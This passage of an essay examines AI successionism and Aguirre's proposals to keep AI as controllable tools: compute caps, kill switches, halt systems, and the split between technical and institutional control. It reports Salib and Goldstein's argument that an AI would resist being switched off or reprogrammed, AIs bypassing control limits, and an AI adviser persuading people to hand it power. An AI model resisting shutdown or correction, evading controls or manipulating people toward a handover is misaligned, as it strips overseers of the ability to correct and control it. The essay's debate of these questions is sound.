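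OpenAI (November 2026) also described new controls in *Managing frontier AI risk*. Its frontier training now has no live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. These measures are evidence against the view that people have already lost control, and they provide the last of Aguirre's five abilities, at least for systems on the company's own computers. But an AI that works 100 times as fast as its human overseers could do nearly an hour of their work in those 35 seconds.

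The time a halt takes is also counted only from when someone orders it. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) separates technical control, which is whether anyone can stop a system, from institutional control, which is whether identifiable people have the information, authority, independence and time to decide to stop it. OpenAI's halt system provides technical control. Institutional control is harder to engineer, because the person who can order the halt may work for a company that loses money, and perhaps its lead, every hour the system is off.

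### Tools instead of successors

Aguirre proposes to keep building AI but avoid AGI, which combines high autonomy, generality and intelligence. He calls this combination the triple intersection and thinks it carries the worst dangers. A self-driving car is autonomous but narrow. A modest personal assistant can be general and autonomous without being brilliant. A very clever system that answers questions on any subject can be passive. He calls all of these Tool AI, meaning AI that people can use and control. Tool AI may still be dangerous, but he compares it to a chainsaw and AGI to a pet tiger.

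The boundary is hard to maintain. Aguirre admits that pushing one of the three features very high tends to raise the others, and a system that only answers questions becomes an agent as soon as someone connects it to software that acts on its answers. By late 2026 the leading companies were selling general-purpose agents that could do a day or more of skilled programming by themselves, and those agents are arguably already inside the triple intersection.

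His rules wouldn't automatically forbid such systems. A developer would need official approval of its safety plan before training one, and before release it would have to guarantee a limit on the risk of major harm and include a kill switch that nobody could remove. Developers would also face strict liability, meaning they would have to pay for harm even if nobody proved negligence. They could avoid this liability by showing that a system was weak, narrow, passive or reliably controllable. Aguirre hopes these rules would lead most developers to build tools instead.

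Aguirre considers a system a tool if it is under meaningful human control, which has two parts in the 2025 essay. People must be closely involved in what the system does and must not delegate the important decisions. And wherever the system acts by itself, its makers must guarantee limits on what it can do. He means that they must give a probability of failure and a reason to believe it, as engineers do for other safety-critical machines. The strongest reason would be a mathematical proof, for instance that a person can always shut the program down. In 2025 this was practical only for short programs and simple properties, and Aguirre was counting on AI to help with longer programs. AI has since become far better at writing proofs that computers can check, so such guarantees now seem more achievable, but people might still be afraid to shut a system down even with proof that they can.

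*AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) argues for limiting AI's control over critical infrastructure rather than its intelligence, because it sees that control as the imminent danger. A highly intelligent system that can't open a valve or move money has to persuade someone who can, and institutions can make that difficult. This approach is attractive because it would allow more intelligent AI than Aguirre would. Its weakness is Aguirre's third route, since competition leads people to give AI control over infrastructure. The paper also concedes that these limits can't stop an agent that bypasses them and acts before anyone responds.

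Aguirre wants a backstop that doesn't depend on judging how clever or independent a system is, so he proposes to cap computation. Computation is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of which is a single piece of arithmetic such as adding or multiplying two numbers. He would start with a limit of 10^27 FLOP (a one followed by 27 zeros) on the total computation behind any AI output, most of which is normally training, and a speed limit of 10^20 FLOP per second on running a system. A system running at that speed would reach 10^27 FLOP in about four months. In March 2025, nobody had used that much computation to train a model. The research group Epoch AI later estimated that Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released that July, had used about half that amount, and that the largest training runs were growing four- to fivefold a year. Companies rarely publish the figures, but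 at that rate the largest runs would have passed 10^27 FLOP around the start of 2026. If so, the cap would now require companies to withdraw models they have already trained, as well as to stop building bigger ones.

The caps also weaken with time. Aguirre cites a study of image recognition in which the computation needed for a given level of performance fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If the same held for the most capable AI, developers would need only about a hundredth of the computation after five years, so a limit of 10^27 FLOP would allow what had once taken 10^29. He would let an international agency lower the limit to compensate, but he accepts that computation might eventually become a poor guide to danger. The speed limit of 10^20 FLOP per second is loose even now. In 2024 he estimated that a model like GPT-4 needs between 10^15 and 10^16 FLOP per second to process text as fast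 as a person, so the limit would allow at least 10,000 of them to run at once.

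## How do defenders of succession answer, and does Aguirre's case hold?

Caps and kill switches are worth having only if people should stay in charge. A successionist can reply that this preference for people is a prejudice, that AI would be safer if it had rights than if people controlled it, that more people will die if AI is delayed, or that nobody can stop succession. Aguirre answers the last two objections directly. He has written much less about prejudice and rights, so readers have to infer most of his reply from what he says on other subjects.

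### Is it prejudice to prefer people?

When Larry Page called Musk a speciesist, he presumably meant that species is the wrong thing to care about. If an AI can suffer, hope and understand as much as a person can, discounting its interests because it isn't human looks a lot like racism. *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, a review of three recent books on the moral status of animals and machines, sets out a principle that many ethicists accept, that beings deserve at least the same rights as people if they can consciously deliberate about what to do at least as well as people can. If there were a trillion such AIs and eight billion people, and the AIs wanted different things from us, counting everyone's interests equally would mean that people nearly always lost.

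But being someone's equal, or even their superior, doesn't entitle you to take their place. In *Should The Future Be Human?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2024), Scott Alexander imagines an alien fleet on its way to kill everyone and take the Earth's resources. The aliens are more advanced than us and presumably just as conscious. Alexander bets that even Page would side with the humans, and points out that nobody would call Native Americans racist for not wanting English colonists to wipe them out. He thinks basic rights to life, liberty and property override any comparison of who is more impressive.

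Aguirre doesn't make this argument, but he could, since he never says that machines would be worth less than people. But it would support only part of his case. The aliens in Alexander's example come to kill, while Alexander says he would be most willing to accept AI successors that didn't want to replace us by force. In his optimistic story, humans may die out because "sexbots were more fun than real relationships". Nobody's rights are violated in that story, so Aguirre would need his separate claim about self-government to object to it.

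Another reply fits Aguirre's proposal better. He wants people not to build these minds, and you can't discriminate against someone who doesn't exist. A couple who decide against a third child haven't treated that child as inferior. A successionist might answer that a universe without the greater minds contains less value. That may be so, but this answer replaces the charge of prejudice with a duty to create as much value as we can, and under that duty the couple would also have to keep having children.

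This reply fails once AIs with interests exist, and nobody can say whether they already do. In a footnote that he kept from 2023 to 2025, Aguirre warns of a "moral" risk that people might create digital beings that can suffer. He says we have no reliable theory of consciousness to tell us which physical systems can suffer, and that an AI's own reports are probably poor evidence. A dispute in September 2026 illustrates the problem with those reports. According to *Microsoft AI Chief Says the Way Anthropic Trains Claude Could Upend Society* (Yildirim, 2026), Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, accused Anthropic of training its model Claude to believe that it is conscious and entitled to rights. Whether or not the accusation is fair, a company can train a model to describe feelings or to deny them, so we learn little from either response about whether it has any.

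Uncertainty about whether an AI can suffer doesn't excuse treating it carelessly. *The Interests of Digital Minds* compares such carelessness to exterminators fumigating a sealed building after hearing what may be knocking inside. This seems to support Aguirre's advice not to build such systems, but his rules restrict AI for being autonomous, general and highly intelligent, not for being able to suffer. A mouse can suffer without having general or high intelligence. A Tool AI might too, in which case its owners could wrong it by retraining it or switching it off whenever that suited them. Aguirre raises this risk but proposes no rule to address it.

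Jack Clark writes in Import AI (2025) that he increasingly thinks self-awareness comes naturally with greater intelligence. If Clark is right, a cap on intelligence would also happen to limit the number of conscious machines, which may give Aguirre some protection. But superintelligence would probably be conscious too, which would remove one of the main doubts about whether it could be a worthy successor.

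### Would AI be safer with rights?

Salib and Goldstein, a law professor and a philosopher, argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026) that people should give AGIs some legal rights to protect humans. They aren't successionists, and their argument doesn't depend on AI being conscious. It starts from the fact that an AI is its maker's property. If an AI shares 40% of its owner's goals, the owner will want to replace it with one that shares 80%. The AI can't achieve its goals if it is switched off or reprogrammed, so it has a reason to resist, and its resistance gives people a stronger reason to shut it down.

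They model this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by attacking, although both would be better off at peace. In an invented example, each side scores 3 if neither attacks and 1 if both do. If only one attacks, it scores 5 and the other scores 0. Attacking therefore scores higher whatever the other side does (5 rather than 3 if the other side doesn't attack, 1 rather than 0 if it does), so both attack and each scores 1 instead of 3.

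Salib and Goldstein propose ordinary commerce between people and AI. An AI could agree to supply a cancer treatment in return for computing power to use as it liked. It would need the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, but not the right to vote. A peace treaty wouldn't help, because if one side broke it, nobody would be left to sue. A bare right not to be shut down wouldn't help either, because people couldn't credibly promise to respect it as AI grew more powerful. If trade were worth another 4 points to each side over the years, and ended when anyone attacked, then staying at peace with a peaceful partner would score 7, more than the 5 from attacking. Attacking would still be the best response to someone about to attack, so in this example trade makes peace possible but doesn't guarantee it.

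Aguirre discussed AI rights on December 2, 2026 in the Future of Life Institute's *Give AI Rights, Lose Control Forever*, a podcast episode whose title is the opposite prediction. The institute also calls AI personhood "a profoundly bad idea" in *Should AIs be people too*. It cites a June 2026 poll in which 77% of registered voters said AI should always be a tool under human control, while 11% said advanced AI should eventually be eligible for legal rights or personhood. The poll is weak evidence against Salib and Goldstein, because someone who opposes AI personhood might still accept letting AI sign contracts.

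Aguirre's 2025 essay contains better material for a reply, though he wrote it for other purposes. Salib and Goldstein find it reassuring that corporations, which are also non-human and pursue their own goals, already have these rights. Aguirre uses corporations as a warning, because they lobby against the rules that bind them. He also writes that "AI systems cannot be held responsible", so the law must hold their makers responsible. Salib and Goldstein would answer that an AI with property has something to lose, so fines can deter it. But a developer could then tell the victims of an accident to sue the AI instead.

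An inhuman future, in Aguirre's sense, could also come about without violence or theft if AIs came to own most of the world's wealth. Suppose they start with 1% of it, and their share of the wealth grows by 30% a year while everyone else's grows by 5%. After about 22 years, AIs would own more than half. People might be richer than ever, but they would no longer make most of the decisions about what gets built.

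Salib and Goldstein expect people to remain useful trading partners even if AI becomes better at everything, because an AI's time may be too valuable to spend on lesser tasks. If an AI earns $10,000 an hour from research and can file papers ten times as fast as a person, it should be willing to pay up to $1,000 for an hour of human filing. This argument holds only while AIs are scarce. If anyone can run another copy for $1 an hour, an hour of human filing is worth 10 cents, and the AI would lose very little by ending the trade.

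The two proposals are partly meant for different situations. Aguirre wants to prevent anyone from building an AI that could fight us, while Salib and Goldstein ask what to do if someone already has, so their case becomes more attractive if his policy fails. But Chesterman (2026), a law professor in Singapore, finds the arguments for AI personhood insufficient so far. He suggests that with superintelligence, whether to grant personhood may depend less on how clever the machines are than on whether humanity can preserve its own "moral and institutional sovereignty", and Aguirre would presumably agree.

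### What does waiting cost?

Aguirre admits that without AGI it will take longer to cure diseases and stop ageing, and he calls this "a real cost." He thinks the loss is modest because Tool AI can provide "(almost) everything" people want. He says we don't need AI to be a nuclear physicist, because we already have nuclear physicists, who could do more with better tools. One of his examples is AlphaFold, a narrow system that predicts protein shapes and took about a hundred-thousandth of the computation used for GPT-4.

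An obvious objection is that the hardest problems may need the features Aguirre wants to restrict. *Our moral obligation toward future sentient AIs* (2024) suggests building AI without an autonomous will or fully general reasoning, and reports the reply that such AI would be less likely to solve cancer, ageing or climate change. This reply is more plausible now that general-purpose agents can do a day or more of skilled programming by themselves, but their success at programming doesn't show that curing cancer needs such an agent.

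Aguirre could reply that an expert with a powerful tool will do as well as an AI working alone, but Alexander describes how this stopped being true in chess. For about ten years after the computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, a grandmaster working with a chess program could beat the program alone, but now the human adds nothing. If science goes the same way, keeping people at the centre of research will slow it down more each year.

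Medicine helps Aguirre's case because doctors have to test a drug on patients and wait for the results, whoever designed it. In chess and mathematics, by contrast, a computer can score a game or check every step of a formal proof, so nobody has to trust the AI that produced it. Aguirre made a related point in a 2023 footnote, writing that turning even very good inventions into working technology often takes far longer than people hope.

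Slow trials limit what AGI could add, but the loss from doing without it could still be large. If autonomous AI could find good treatments years before scientists with tools did, Aguirre was too confident when he wrote that "we may lose surprisingly little". He would then have to rely on his argument that almost everyone will still benefit if we wait, which depends on how long the wait is. About 60 million people die each year, so a five-year delay would come too late for some 300 million, or roughly 4% of those now alive. AGI wouldn't have saved all of them, and "almost everyone" is a fair description of the other 96%. A forty-year delay would come too late for most people who are now over fifty, and they could reasonably object that they hadn't agreed to it.

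This objection makes more sense coming from people who want cures than from successionists. Someone who mainly values billions of years of posthuman life should hardly mind waiting. A century is one fifty-millionth of five billion years, so even a tiny improvement in the odds of a good successor would justify a delay of that length.

### Fate or choice?

Aguirre calls the inevitability of AGI "a choice masquerading as fate". His evidence is that humanity has chosen not to develop some technologies and has stopped developing others. His examples in 2023 were human cloning, human germline engineering (changing genes that children will inherit), eugenics and advanced bioweapons.

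The record is more mixed than his list suggests. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and then secretly ran an enormous programme to make them. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of gene-edited babies, and later went to prison. Neither case made the practice normal, so the restraints did some good. But a single violation of a ban on superintelligence could be enough to cause the harm the ban was meant to prevent.

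Aguirre's best answer is that powerful AI needs rare equipment. Only one company, ASML, makes the machines that etch the most advanced chips, and TSMC manufactures the vast majority of those chips. Governments could therefore watch a few suppliers instead of every laboratory. He also concedes that the world has a poor record of stopping great powers from developing technology they strongly want, so America and China would each have to decide for themselves not to build superintelligence. His precedent is the Cold War, when both sides had a selfish reason to negotiate once they understood that nuclear winter could destroy a country even if its enemy never fired back.

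Richard Sutton and Aguirre are both partly right, because they are talking about different choices. If one company stops, its competitors will probably continue, and Aguirre says that no participant in such a race can stop unilaterally. AGI therefore looks inevitable to any single company. All the companies and governments could still decide together not to build it, but Sutton thinks they won't. The belief that AGI is inevitable also makes it more likely, since everyone who holds it has a reason to keep racing.

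In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit suggests why successionist beliefs attract people. Many people who build AI know the arguments that it could be catastrophic. They also want to think of themselves as good, dread becoming obsolete, and have grown up believing that progress improves life. Kulveit thinks these attitudes conflict painfully, and that ideas that relieve the conflict will spread whether or not they are true. Successionism relieves it very well because, if AIs are our children and their rise is destiny, the people building them are heroes.

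This may be right, but it doesn't refute successionism, because a belief can be true even if people hold it to avoid a frightening alternative. Kulveit accepts this and sets aside the truth of the claims for most of the essay, though he says he considers successionist ideologies false and dangerous. One commenter objected that it is bad form to psychologise opponents before answering their arguments, and that someone could write a very similar essay about AI safety. Kulveit replied that he had some of the same concerns about the spread of "doom" beliefs.

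His account has a narrower use in judging how much weight to give agreement among people at AI companies. If many of them come to favour succession, we should give their agreement less weight than we would normally give expert testimony, because they have strong motives to believe it, and examine their reasons instead. We should examine the racers' reasons too. They may well want power, as Aguirre suspects, and still be right that someone else will build AGI if they don't.

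### Could people choose succession?

In the 2025 essay, Aguirre concedes that humanity might eventually conclude that "running the world is better left to the machines", provided people are persuaded that the machines would govern better than humans do and treat people well. He insists that people should make this decision with a deep scientific understanding of AI and after a meaningful, inclusive global discussion.

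Aguirre therefore rejects succession by default, but not every possible handover. He seems to think that humanity may give up self-government but that nobody may take it without permission, even to govern better. This would explain why he objects to a takeover by a kind AI. His concession allows for AI government but not human extinction, since machines can only "treat us well" if we are still here. A successionist like Faggella could accept his conditions and still disagree with him about whether to work towards a handover or merely keep the option open.

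Kulveit similarly says that a future humanity might want some kind of handover, but that people should first become much wiser, individually and together. Aguirre grants that some form of succession might one day be good, but not that the succession we are likely to get would be. Kulveit accuses successionists of defending the first, more modest claim and then acting as if they had shown the second.

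Aguirre says little about what would make the decision legitimate. A discussion has to end in a decision, and he doesn't say who would vote, how large a majority they would need, or what would happen to those who refused. If 60% of humanity voted for a handover, more than three billion people could lose their say in the future against their will. Many countries require more than a simple majority to change their constitutions, even though those changes are usually reversible. Requiring unanimity would be fairer to dissenters, but eight billion people will never all agree.

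Future generations pose a harder problem, because they can't vote. Kulveit says current humans have no moral right to make extinction-level decisions for them. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* that freedom doesn't include the freedom to sell yourself into slavery, and a permanent handover would also give up the freedom of people not yet born. If that reasoning is correct, no vote could make an irreversible handover legitimate, and Aguirre has conceded too much. He could instead allow only a handover that later generations could revoke, but he would then have to explain how they could take power back from a superintelligence.

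The scientific condition is also hard to meet. People would need good evidence about how a superintelligence behaves before trusting it with the world, yet Aguirre wants nobody to build one until they can guarantee its safety. Researchers could study weaker systems, and perhaps prove some things about stronger ones, but they might never learn enough to satisfy him.

AIs could also influence the decision. Aguirre warns that an adviser far more capable than us could argue just as convincingly for the opposite course. Courts are suspicious when a lawyer drafts a client's will and inherits under it, and an AI that advised people to put it in charge would deserve at least as much suspicion. If AIs had gained political rights by then, they might also vote, and anyone with enough computers could create a billion new voters overnight.

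Finally, people would have to be able to say no. If nobody remembered how to run essential services without AI, voters in a referendum on leaving the machines in charge could not safely reject it.
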